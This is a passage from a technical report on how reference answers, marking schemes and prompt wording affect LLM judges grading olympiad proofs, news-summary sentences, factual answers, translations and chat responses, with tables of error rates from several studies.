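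Judges can follow a wrong reference too readily when they know little about the answer themselves. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four judges checked the values that models had entered when using software tools. A typical value would be the travel date in a flight booking, which no judge could have learned in training. The researchers changed the correct value in the reference to a wrong one and left the rest of the text alone. On two of three benchmarks, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. Results differed on the third benchmark, where the wrong values came from a rule and the judges usually recognized them as wrong even without the reference.

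### Testing whether a judge uses its references

GPT-4o's 98.5% accuracy on SciQ with correct references does not show that it used them, since all four rules in the earlier table score 100% when the references are correct. It could have graded correctly by comparing each answer with the reference, by relying on its own knowledge, or by some mixture of the two.

Withholding the reference shows whether the judge needs it. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) did this with 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, and the judges' agreement with the computed answers fell sharply. On easier questions, a judge may grade well without the reference but still use it when given one, so swapping the reference is more informative. A developer can put plausible wrong references into a sample and count both kinds of error. This needs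 little human labelling, because the expected verdicts follow from which reference each response was written to match.

The result matters more for some answer keys than for others. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, but the references for 50 of those questions are wrong. At the error rates for plausible swaps on FreshQA, GPT-4o and GPT-5 would both reject nearly all of the model's answers to those 50 questions. The model would score about 950 with GPT-5 as the judge but about 920 with GPT-4o, which also rejects about 3% of true responses when the reference is correct. If the 50 references are instead correct updates that the judges haven't learned, and the model's answers match them, GPT-5 would accept all 50 and GPT-4o would reject about 10.

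## Competition proofs with one reference solution and many valid routes

A correct proof can differ from the reference solution in every step, while a correct short answer usually differs from its key only in notation, units or detail, if at all. A judge that simply compares a response with the reference could therefore reject correct proofs far more often than correct short answers. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had six models grade competition proofs with and without reference solutions and marking schemes. For the best judge, OpenAI's o3, a reference solution alone reduced the average error by about a fifth, and a marking scheme alone reduced it by more than a third. Strong proofs generally scored higher when o3 had both, but the study did not separate out those that took an unusual route.

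### One problem with several proofs

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial P(x) of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k below n, every real factor of P of degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution is a proof by contradiction that assumes every root is real. It reduces the problem to n = k + 1 by keeping only k + 1 of the roots, then writes P as (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ). Dividing P by each factor separately gives n polynomials of degree k, each of which must have a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients cannot be zero, which leaves n − 2 positions, so two of the n polynomials must have a zero in the same position.

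Suppose these two come from dividing by the first factor and by the second, and let Q be what remains of P after dividing by both. If b and c are the coefficients of Q that determine the shared position, then

r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0.

Since r₁ and r₂ differ, b and c are both zero. The solution ends with a lemma that a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row cannot have only distinct real roots, which contradicts the assumption.

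The reference gives two proofs of this lemma. The polynomial x³ − 8, whose coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and −8, illustrates both.

- By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a polynomial has a root between any two of the polynomial's real roots. If x³ − 8 had three distinct real roots, its derivative would have two. But the derivative is 3x², whose only root is 0.
- By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. Replacing x with −x gives the same limit for negative roots. There is one sign change in x³ − 8 and none in −x³ − 8, so x³ − 8 has at most one real root.

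These arguments have no step in common. The marking scheme accepts either.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Show that two of the polynomials have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Show that Q has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove the lemma with Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule | 2 |

Newton's inequalities give another valid proof. For a polynomial with distinct nonzero real roots, they require the square of each inner coefficient to be greater than a positive multiple of the product of its two neighbours. Two zero coefficients in a row would make this 0 > 0, which is false. The scheme does not mention Newton's inequalities, so a judge that follows it literally could withhold the last 2 points, while one that checks whether the argument proves the lemma would award them.

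### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Ma and colleagues' dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, attempted each problem, and experts with olympiad-level experience scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point on 87.5% of those.

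Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions. The experts graded with these schemes but treated them as a guide to the expected route, so a valid proof by another method could earn full marks. This makes their scores more useful for finding false rejections than the labels in the finance study, whose annotators had to grade strictly against the reference. However, the experts used the same schemes as the judges and could also consult an AI-generated judgment.

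The table gives each judge's mean absolute error, the average distance in points between its scores and the experts'. The number in brackets is the judge's bias, the average difference with the sign kept. A positive bias means the judge scored higher than the experts on average.

| Judge | Nothing | Reference | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 (+0.92) | 1.330 (+0.48) | 1.069 (−0.38) | 0.964 (−0.01) |
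| GPT-5 | 1.708 (+1.03) | 1.400 (+0.80) | 1.018 (−0.18) | 1.055 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 (+1.50) | 1.910 (+1.29) | 1.142 (+0.15) | 1.342 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.914 (+1.57) | 1.504 (+0.95) | 1.234 (+0.31) | 1.367 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 (+2.58) | 2.736 (+2.45) | 1.298 (+0.42) | 1.357 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 (+2.61) | 2.371 (+1.89) | 1.827 (+1.00) | 2.197 (+1.82) |

When they saw only the problem and the proof, every judge scored too high. The experts' scores averaged about 2.4, so giving every proof 0 would have produced an error of about 2.4. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had larger errors than that.

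A reference solution reduced every judge's error, though only slightly for DeepSeek-R1, and all six judges still scored too high on average. The marking scheme helped much more. One likely reason is that most of the proofs were incomplete. A reference solution shows a finished proof, but the judge still has to decide how much an unfinished one is worth. The USAMO scheme specifies this for some cases, such as giving at most 3 points to a proof that stops after finding two polynomials with a zero in the same position.

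With the scheme alone, o3 and GPT-5 gave scores that were slightly too low. Adding the reference solution removed nearly all of o3's bias and reduced its error a little further, although the 95% intervals overlap. The other five judges had larger errors with both documents than with the scheme alone.

### Strict and flexible instructions

The prompt may have caused the low scores with the scheme alone, because the instructions changed along with the documents. The scheme-only prompt required the judge to follow the scheme exactly, while the reference-only prompt stated that other solutions could be valid. The standard prompt, used with both documents, was more flexible still. It described the scheme as advisory and told the judge to award points when a step in a different method served the same purpose as a step in the scheme.

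Ma and colleagues tested flexible, minimal and strict versions of the instructions on three judges, which were given both documents. The strict version required the judge to follow the scheme when assigning points. The table again gives the mean absolute error, with the bias in brackets.

| Judge | Flexible | Minimal | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 (−0.01) | 1.039 (+0.17) | 1.095 (−0.30) |
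| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 (+0.63) | 1.424 (+0.83) | 1.231 (+0.32) |
| o4-mini | 1.367 (+0.76) | 1.360 (+0.72) | 1.266 (+0.40) |

Strict instructions lowered the average score by 0.30 to 0.37 points for all three judges compared with flexible ones. Gemini and o4-mini had been scoring too high, so this brought them closer to the experts, but it moved o3 further away. Ma and colleagues suggest that strong models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. But taking a third of a point off every score could produce a similar pattern, so the result does not show that o3 was better at recognizing alternative methods.

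The biases under strict instructions are close to those with the scheme alone, which were −0.38 for o3, +0.15 for Gemini and +0.31 for o4-mini. The harshness with the scheme alone therefore seems to come mostly from the instruction to follow it exactly rather than from the missing reference solution.

Strict instructions also made the judges slightly worse at ranking the three proofs of each problem. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.50 to 0.46 for o3, with similar drops for Gemini and o4-mini. Deducting the same amount from every proof would not have changed the rankings, so the strict prompt must have affected some proofs more than others. Proofs that took a valid alternative route may have been among those that lost the most points, but the drops in tau are small enough to be due to chance.

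### Marking schemes that the experts had not used

As in the finance study, giving a judge the experts' material could raise its agreement with them. To measure this effect, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a different marking scheme. They generated one set of new schemes with Gemini, using the original prompt, and another with o3.

| What o3 had when grading | Mean absolute error |
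|---|---|
| Reference only | 1.330 |
| Reference and a scheme written by o3 | 1.196 |
| Reference and a new scheme written by Gemini | 1.156 |
| Reference and the experts' scheme | 0.964 |

The new schemes still helped, but provided only 37% to 48% of the improvement that came from adding the experts' scheme to the reference. Since the same model wrote the new Gemini schemes from the same prompt, they should be about as good as the originals. The 0.19-point difference between them is probably the benefit of sharing a scheme with the experts.

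The experts also found that the generated schemes usually tied partial credit to the steps of the official solution. For one problem from another American olympiad, the contest's scheme gave partial credit for proving a weaker bound, with more points for stronger bounds, while the generated schemes gave credit for steps of the official solution. A contestant who proved a useful bound by another route could earn points under the contest's scheme but none under the generated ones. This problem mainly affects incomplete proofs, because a judge can award full marks to a complete proof without matching its steps to the scheme.

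### What happened to strong proofs

Ma and colleagues compared o3's scores with no extra material and with both documents. Without help, o3 over-scored weak proofs (expert scores of 0 to 2) by 1.7 points on average. With both documents, it gave strong proofs (expert scores of 5 to 7) 0.8 points more on average.

o3 graded one of its own flawed proofs, written for a 2022 problem from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Without help, o3 described the proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With both documents, it identified a central inequality that did not always hold and gave the proof 1. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof was well presented but had a fundamental logical error.

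Strong proofs gained points on average, which is evidence that the documents did not make o3 mark down good work in general or anything that looked different. But the average combines proofs that follow the reference with proofs that do not, so it can rise even if o3 marks down the second group. If nine out of ten strong proofs gained 1.2 points each and the tenth, which used an unusual method, lost 2.8, the average gain would still be 0.8.

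A more direct test would be to grade the same correct proof against two different correct references. For the USAMO problem, one reference could prove the lemma with Rolle's theorem and the other with Descartes' rule. A judge that accepts valid alternatives would give the proof the same score both times.

The causes of under-scoring provide some indirect evidence. Ma and colleagues built a grader called ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with both documents and flexible instructions and takes the median score. Its mean absolute error was 0.926. It scored 12.2% of proofs more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high. They read 50 proofs with large errors and identified three common reasons for low scores:

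- **Abandoned attempts.** The grader penalized early mistakes even when the writer had started again and found a valid proof. DeepSeek-R1 did this in one problem, where it first wrote incorrect equations about divisors.
- **Double penalties.** The grader withheld points for a flaw, then made a further deduction for the same flaw. This could reduce a partly correct proof to 0.
- **Excessive demands for detail.** The grader treated a trivial omission or small slip as if it invalidated everything that followed. One proof used coordinates correctly but mislabelled a point, and the grader considered its later claims about angles and lines unproven.

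None of these involves rejecting a method because it differs from the reference. This error may be uncommon, but it could also be absent from a list of common causes if few of the 50 proofs took an unusual route.

The errors also varied with the model that wrote the proofs. In a single run with both documents, o3 scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low and Gemini's 0.31 too high. The experts gave o3's proofs an average of about 2.9 and Gemini's about 2.5. Adding o3's errors to these averages gives about 2.5 for o3 and 2.8 for Gemini, so o3's scores would rank the two models in the wrong order.

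Choosing the best proof from a set is less sensitive to false rejections. For each of 29 problems, ProofGrader chose one of 16 proofs by o3, and the experts gave its choices an average score of 4.14. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62, while those of a judge that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. ProofGrader could wrongly reject an unusual proof and still do well on this test if the set contained an equally good conventional one.

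### Choosing among several reference solutions

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) handled alternative methods by collecting many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups the solutions by their main ideas. It then finds the group closest to the candidate proof and uses a solution from that group as the reference. In the full version, it also writes a marking scheme for that solution before grading.

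For the USAMO lemma, this could match a proof by Descartes' rule with a reference that uses the same rule. But the judge has to choose a group even when none resembles the proof. The grouping prompt also keeps attempts that may be incomplete or incorrect, and it favours short ones. The grading prompt describes the reference as guaranteed to be correct, but the workflow has no separate step for checking this.

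The grading prompt has four rules for a main step that differs from the reference:

- The step must provide an equivalent insight into the problem.
- Later steps must follow logically from it.
- It must not contradict key facts in the reference solution.
- The writer must justify it completely. An incomplete alternative earns nothing, even if its main idea is correct.

The rule about contradictions is reasonable when the reference is correct, because two valid proofs cannot establish contradictory facts. The requirement for an equivalent insight is more questionable, since a new proof may solve the problem without using the reference's insight. The last rule gives less credit to incomplete alternatives than to incomplete versions of the reference. Under the instructions for writing schemes, someone who completes two of four parts of a 2-point step might receive 1 point, while someone who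 gets equally far with an alternative receives 0.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested several versions on two sets of proofs. One came from MathArena, a site where people grade models' solutions to recent competitions. The other contained Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to 90 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The table gives the mean absolute error on a 7-point scale.

| What the judge used | MathArena | Shortlist |
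|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference only | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Reference and scheme weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Reference and scheme independent of method | 1.26 | 1.20 |

As in ProofBench, the reference alone helped only a little. On MathArena, the judge's error was still higher than the error of about 1.87 that would result from giving every proof the average score. Adding a grading scheme helped much more. The judge wrote its own scheme, so the gain cannot come from sharing one with the human graders. The versions with schemes also told the judge to analyse errors in more detail, which may explain part of the gain.

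The method-independent scheme describes what a proof has to establish without naming a technique. For example, it might give points for proving a lower bound, where an ordinary scheme would require a particular inequality. It did no better overall than the version that kept the reference's approach and gave more points to difficult ideas, even though it should help proofs that take a different valid route. Either such proofs were rare in this set or the judge was already giving them reasonable credit.

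On the shortlist problems, all the versions gave 6 or 7 points to the solutions that people had marked as fully correct. This is the most direct evidence here that a reference need not cause a judge to reject complete proofs. However, Gemini was grading its own work, and in ProofBench it scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high even with the reference and the marking scheme. Another judge might have given lower scores.

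### University proofs and students' solutions

In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 human experts grade more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. The instructions explicitly required the experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different valid route from the reference.

Seven models then graded the proofs with rubrics the experts had refined, and several were too generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on average and Llama 4 Maverick's up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, so it must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs the experts failed (22.5 out of 32.3). It failed only 9.8% of all proofs, so it rejected at most 14.5% of those the experts passed. A judge this lenient is unlikely to reject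 many unusual proofs, but it is of little use for finding mistakes.

Language models wrote all the proofs discussed so far. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on 224 exam solutions by high-school students and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems. The judges had a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric for both sets.

| | Students' solutions | Models' solutions |
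|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro gave the same score as the expert | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro was at least 2 points off | 28.7% | 12.8% |

The other three judges also did worse on the students' solutions. A second human grader gave the same score on 82% of a sample of 50 student solutions and was never 2 or more points off, so the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently. Mao and colleagues found that students made more varied errors than models did, which may make their work harder to grade. Differences in the mix of scores between the two sets could also affect how often a judge matches the expert exactly.

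Most of Gemini's large errors on students' work came from leniency. Mao and colleagues examined 64 solutions that it misgraded by at least 2 points. In 26, the main problem was how severely Gemini penalized a mistake, and it often gave credit for work that followed a calculation error when the rubric did not allow it. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In the remaining 18, skipped steps or unusual formatting led to the error. Even if all 18 were correct solutions that Gemini had marked down, they would make up only 8% of the students' work.

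## News summaries compared with single-answer questions

Two good summaries of the same news story can report different facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested references on news summaries and on factual questions with one right answer. When the judge already had the news article, adding a correct reference summary more than doubled its false rejections. On the factual questions, a reference answer made the same judge more accurate. The researchers conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. The results fit this explanation, but the two tests also differed in other ways.

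The study is an October 2026 preprint by three researchers at the company Hosho. They recorded predictions before the runs, but in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify the dates. Both predictions about reference summaries held, but the researchers wrote each one after seeing some of the results being compared. The reference test on factual questions was exploratory, with no recorded prediction. The researchers ran the reference conditions of both tests three times, with nearly identical results, but only with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

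### A reference summary beside the article

The summaries came from the FRANK dataset. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three crowd workers check each sentence of model-written summaries against the news article. The majority verdict became the label, and on a sample of 201 sentences it agreed closely with an expert's (kappa = 0.86). Because the workers checked against the article, a true sentence counts as correct even if the reference summary omits it, so these labels can reveal false rejections, unlike those in the finance study.

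The Hosho researchers used 632 sentences, 320 faulty and 312 correct, from 310 summaries. The judge described the errors it found in each summary, and a smaller model matched these descriptions to sentences. A sentence counted as rejected if the judge reported an error in it in any of three runs. The researchers use "false positive" for a correct sentence flagged as faulty, which is a false rejection in this report's terms.

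| What the judge had besides the summary | Correct sentences rejected | Faulty sentences rejected | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 93% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 31% | 84% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 95% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 93% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision here is the share of rejected sentences that really were faulty. Rejecting every sentence would give 0.506, so the judge did little better than that without the article. (The 95% in the table follows from the other figures in its row.)

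The reference summary was no substitute for the article, since the judge did about as well with only the reference as with neither text. Its false rejections rose from 80% to 85% when it was given the reference, but whether this rise is statistically significant depends on how complaints are matched to sentences. The p-value is 0.133 with the main method and 0.047 with a stricter one based on the text the judge quotes.

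Adding the reference to the article had the larger effect. The article had raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference removed 0.160 (82%) of that gain and 74% of the gain in balanced accuracy.

The judge caught more faulty sentences when it had both the article and the reference, but its extra rejections were no better than random. With the article alone, it accepted about 217 correct sentences and 50 faulty ones. With the reference added, it rejected about 122 more correct sentences and 28 more faulty ones, which is 56% of each accepted group. Rejecting 56% of the accepted sentences at random would have worked equally well.

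### Correct sentences that the reference leaves out

According to the researchers, a reference summary covers only part of the article, so the judge rejects correct sentences about the rest of it because it finds no support for them in the reference.

They do not quote a FRANK sentence that the judge rejected for this reason, but a short text that Pagnoni and colleagues use to explain types of error can illustrate it. It reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. It adds that scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA to produce the vaccine, and that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine had begun. Suppose the reference summary is "The first Ebola vaccine won US approval in 2019, five years after the outbreak."

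| Sentence in the candidate summary | Article | Reference summary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2014. | Contradicts it | Contradicts it | Faulty |
| China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | Does not mention China | Does not mention it | Faulty |
| Scientists sequenced the DNA of Ebola. | Supports it | Does not mention it | Correct |

A judge with only the reference cannot tell whether the sentence about China or the one about DNA is correct, because the reference mentions neither. If it rejects whatever is missing from the reference, it wrongly rejects the sentence about DNA. Under a grading prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), absence from the reference does not count as contradiction, a rule much like the remedy considered earlier for the fire-safety answers. A judge following that rule would accept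 the sentence about DNA but might also accept the one about China. Additions like the one about China were one of the two most common types of error in FRANK's one-sentence summaries.

A judge that also has the article can look up both sentences there, so it should not need the reference. Yet with both documents, its false-rejection rate was 70%, closer to the rate with the reference alone (85%) than with the article alone (31%). The researchers suggest that the judge still used the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, though they describe this as an interpretation. They do not report a direct test, which would compare how often the judge rejected correct sentences that the reference covers with how often it rejected correct sentences that the reference omits.

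Another of their experiments, which used answers that models had written from retrieved passages, supports the idea that the judge treats missing support as an error. The judge made an average of 12.4 complaints about each error-free answer when it had no passages, 7.5 when it had the right passages, and 20.9 when it had passages from an unrelated item.

The problem with reference summaries is probably not that they are short. In a test on 166 answers, the researchers gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source, and made only slightly more false complaints. The researchers chose those sentences because they were relevant to the claims, whereas the writer of a reference summary chooses what seems important in the article.

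The prompt may also have contributed. The researchers used the same prompt in every condition, changing only the block of supporting material. If the prompt presented the reference as material the summary had to follow, it could have led the judge to reject sentences the reference did not support. A prompt that describes the reference as one good summary among many might produce fewer false rejections, and similar prompts exist for chat responses.

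### A reference answer to a factual question

For the comparison with single-answer questions, the researchers used *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which pairs each question's correct answer, taken from an existing dataset, with a wrong answer written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers by different methods and kept the more plausible one. In one example, the question is which US highway leads to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The correct answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong one is U.S. Highway 70. The source knowledge is a short passage about the road and the nearby town of Morehead, from which a reader can work out the answer.

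The judge graded 500 such pairs, or 1,000 responses. It saw the question in all four conditions.

| What the judge had besides the question and response | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 83% | 0.645 |
| Source knowledge | 15% | 85% | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 4% | 88% | 0.919 |
| Knowledge and reference answer | – | – | 0.903 |

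Adding the reference to the source knowledge raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 (interval 0.033 to 0.067), to about 0.903. This was still slightly lower than with the reference alone.

The researchers caution that the task is easy with a reference, because the correct responses repeat it. When the reference is "U.S. Highway 60", so is the correct response. A program that accepted only exact copies would get nearly every item right, so a score of 0.919 is not impressive. The judge rejected 4.4% of the correct responses even though they repeated the reference.

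The researchers consider the wrong responses a fairer comparison. The judge rejected 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with the source knowledge, a difference of 16 responses out of 500. About three quarters of the reference's advantage in balanced accuracy came from the correct responses, where the judge only had to recognize a copy of the reference. The test also has no valid alternatives to the reference, so it cannot show whether a reference would make the judge reject them.

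The reference also looks more useful because balanced accuracy without it started at only 0.645. The reference improved on that score by 0.274, but it improved by only 0.129 on the score of a judge that saw the response without the question. That judge reached 0.790 because it rejected 20% of correct responses instead of 54%. The researchers had predicted that removing the question would lower balanced accuracy. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and use it like a reference, which resembles the problem with self-generated references. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

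### How far the number of acceptable answers explains the difference

The two tests used different rules for combining the judge's three runs. A summary sentence counted as rejected if the judge complained about it in any run, while a HaluEval response counted as rejected only if the judge rejected it in at least two. If a judge had a 33% chance of rejecting a correct item in each run, and the runs were independent, the rule for summaries would reject it 70% of the time and the majority rule about 25%. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes across runs, so the gap is smaller, but it still makes the false-rejection rates on the two tasks hard to compare. The difference in rules cannot explain why adding the reference hurt performance on summaries, because all four summary conditions used the same rule.

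The summary results also depend on the model that matched the judge's complaints to sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 rechecked a sample of that model's decisions on faulty sentences. With no article, Haiku counted 75% of the errors as found by the judge, while the original matcher counted 96%. With the article, the figures were 72% and 91%. The two matchers differed by a similar amount in both conditions, so the benefit of the article is probably real even if the exact rates are inaccurate. The recheck did not include the conditions with a reference summary.

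The tasks also differ in a more basic way. In FRANK, a sentence is correct if the article supports it. The article is therefore the standard for grading, and the reference summary only repeats part of it. In HaluEval, the reference contains the whole answer, and finding that answer in the source knowledge takes more work. A reference summary might be more useful for judging whether a summary includes the important points, but FRANK's labels cover only factual errors.

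Translation is a useful third case because a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, gave language-model judges the same four combinations of source and reference. The table includes their results for GPT-3.5, which show how often it ranked two translation systems in the same order as human raters. The other two columns give balanced accuracy, so results can be compared only within a column.

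| What the judge had | News summaries | Single-answer questions | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 | 0.759 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 | 0.891 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 | 0.876 |

A reference translation helped slightly more than the source, even though it was one of many acceptable answers. This counts against the idea that references harm grading whenever several answers are acceptable. The reference probably helped because a faithful translation contains nearly the same information as the reference, while a faithful summary may contain facts that the reference omits. However, ranking translation systems is a less demanding test, because a judge that marked down every system's unusual translations equally could still rank the systems correctly. GPT-3.5 is also an old judge, and it may have compared texts more easily when both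 were in the same language.

Even a reference translation can be more specific than the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) discuss the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity is still valid, but a judge that follows the reference could mark it down. They argue that the source should be the standard and the reference only supporting evidence.

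They also found that automatic metrics trained to score translations can depend heavily on the reference even when they also have the source. For 6,902 good translations, they replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated one. The average score from COMET, a widely used metric, fell from 0.88 to 0.84 when the source was replaced and to 0.45 when the reference was replaced. Two newer metrics were more balanced but still reacted more to the reference overall. These metrics are not prompted language models, and an unrelated reference is a harsher test than a correct one, but the results resemble the judge's behavior on FRANK.

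The evidence from FRANK therefore favors using the article alone to check facts in a news summary. Supplying the source does not always help, though. On HaluEval's summaries of long documents, the Hosho researchers found that it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In translations from English into German and Russian, supplying the source reduced the share of errors the judge found by 7 and 11 percentage points.

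## Chat responses with no uniquely right answer

A judge can check a news summary against the article, but many chat requests come with no such text. If someone asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the judge has only the request, the response and perhaps another post as a reference. Two research groups have tried to make references useful for such requests. One uses a revised version of the response as the reference, while the other keeps a fixed reference and changes the judge's instructions for using it. Both methods raised average agreement with human preferences, especially for weaker judges, but neither study measured how often judges marked down a good response for differing from the reference.

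### When a reference resembles the responses

In *REVISEVAL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses to MT-Bench questions and used GPT-4's answer to each question as the reference. They grouped the pairs by how similar the responses were to the reference according to BERTScore, a program that compares the meanings of words in two texts. In each pair, they counted the response with the higher BERTScore as the winner. This rule matched human preferences more often as similarity increased, and in the most similar groups it matched them more often than GPT-4 judging without a reference. GPT-4's agreement with people stayed roughly level across the groups.

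This analysis did not give the reference to a judge. It shows that text similarity is a poor measure of quality when good responses look different from the reference, but a judge that can process the meaning of both texts might grade more accurately. The groups probably also differ in the kinds of questions they contain, since two answers to a math problem tend to resemble each other more than two blog posts do.

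A second comparison did use GPT-4 as a judge that read the reference. For six tasks, the table gives the similarity between responses and references. It also gives the judge's agreement with people when it read the reference, divided by its agreement without one. The last two columns give the same figures with the revised responses that Zhang and colleagues propose as references.

| Task | Similarity, ordinary reference | Agreement ratio | Similarity, revision | Agreement ratio |
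|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 1.20 | 63 | 1.18 |
| Describing data in words | 59 | 0.98 | 76 | 1.00 |
| MT-Bench | 25 | 1.00 | 30 | 1.02 |
| News summaries | 24 | 1.02 | 36 | 1.06 |
| AlpacaFarm (varied instructions) | 13 | 0.95 | 36 | 1.03 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.74 | 28 | 1.05 |

GPT-4 wrote the ordinary references for MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, and people wrote the rest. Human references helped most with translations and did the most harm with story endings, where almost any plot is acceptable. Similarity between references and responses does not fully explain these differences, because references for describing data were very similar to the responses and still did not help. The small gain on news summaries is compatible with the harm found in the FRANK test, since people here also rated qualities such as fluency and coherence.

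### Revising the response to make a reference

Zhang and colleagues' method, RevisEval, has two steps. For single-answer grading, they write

r* = R(y | x, a)

s = F(y | x, a, r*)

Here x is the instruction, y is the response, and a is the grading criterion, such as fluency. The reviser R, a language model, improves the response on that criterion or returns it unchanged if it is already good enough. The judge F then scores the original response using the revision r* as the reference.

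In one example, the instruction is to convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit and the response is 77 °F. The reviser corrects this to 59 °F, and the judge only has to notice that the numbers differ. If the response were a blog post about Hawaii's volcanoes, the revision would presumably still be about volcanoes, so the judge would have no reason to penalize the post for leaving out the beaches.

For pairwise comparison, the method picks one of the two responses at random and revises it, using the other as guidance. The judge then compares both responses with this revision. Zhang and colleagues also tried merging the two responses, which produced illogical texts, and revising each one separately, which favored whichever response the revision came from. Random selection spreads any such advantage evenly over many comparisons, but in a single comparison, the judge may still compare a valid response with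 a revision of the other one.

In another example, an ordinary reference misled the judge. The instruction was to classify "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group. Response A was "Happy -> Emotions" and response B was "Emotions". With GPT-4's own answer, that the words are synonyms, as the reference, the judge faulted both responses for not mentioning synonyms and chose A. With the revised reference, "Emotions", the judge chose B, as people had.

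The next table gives accuracy, meaning how often the judge chose the response people preferred. LLMBar contains pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not, though the worse response often looks more polished. Zhang and colleagues trained the Llama judge separately for each method, using GPT-4's evaluations.

| Judge and reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
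| GPT-4, no reference | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4, its own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4, its own revision | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reference | 67.4% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answer | 74.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own revision | 75.2% | 64.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4's answer | 78.0% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4's revision | 79.3% | 67.1% | 64.9% |

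On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 became a worse judge when it used its own answer as the reference, and a slightly better one when it used a revision. On LLMBar, the ordinary answer worked at least as well as the revision. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to LLMBar's instructions having one ideal response. For Llama, who wrote the reference mattered more than how it was produced. An ordinary answer by GPT-4 helped Llama more on all three sets than its own revision did.

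On AlpacaFarm, the evidence that judging with a revision beats judging without a reference is weak. The 2-point gain is 10 of 501 pairs. The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of the pairs, or about 114, so the judge was right on about 62 of these with the revision and about 52 without a reference. Chance could easily produce that difference (p ≈ 0.4). The same calculation for revisions against GPT-4's ordinary answers gives about 67 to 41, a gap that chance is much less likely to produce (p ≈ 0.02). The evidence is therefore stronger that revisions avoid the harm of an ordinary reference than that they improve on having none.

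### Errors that survive the revision

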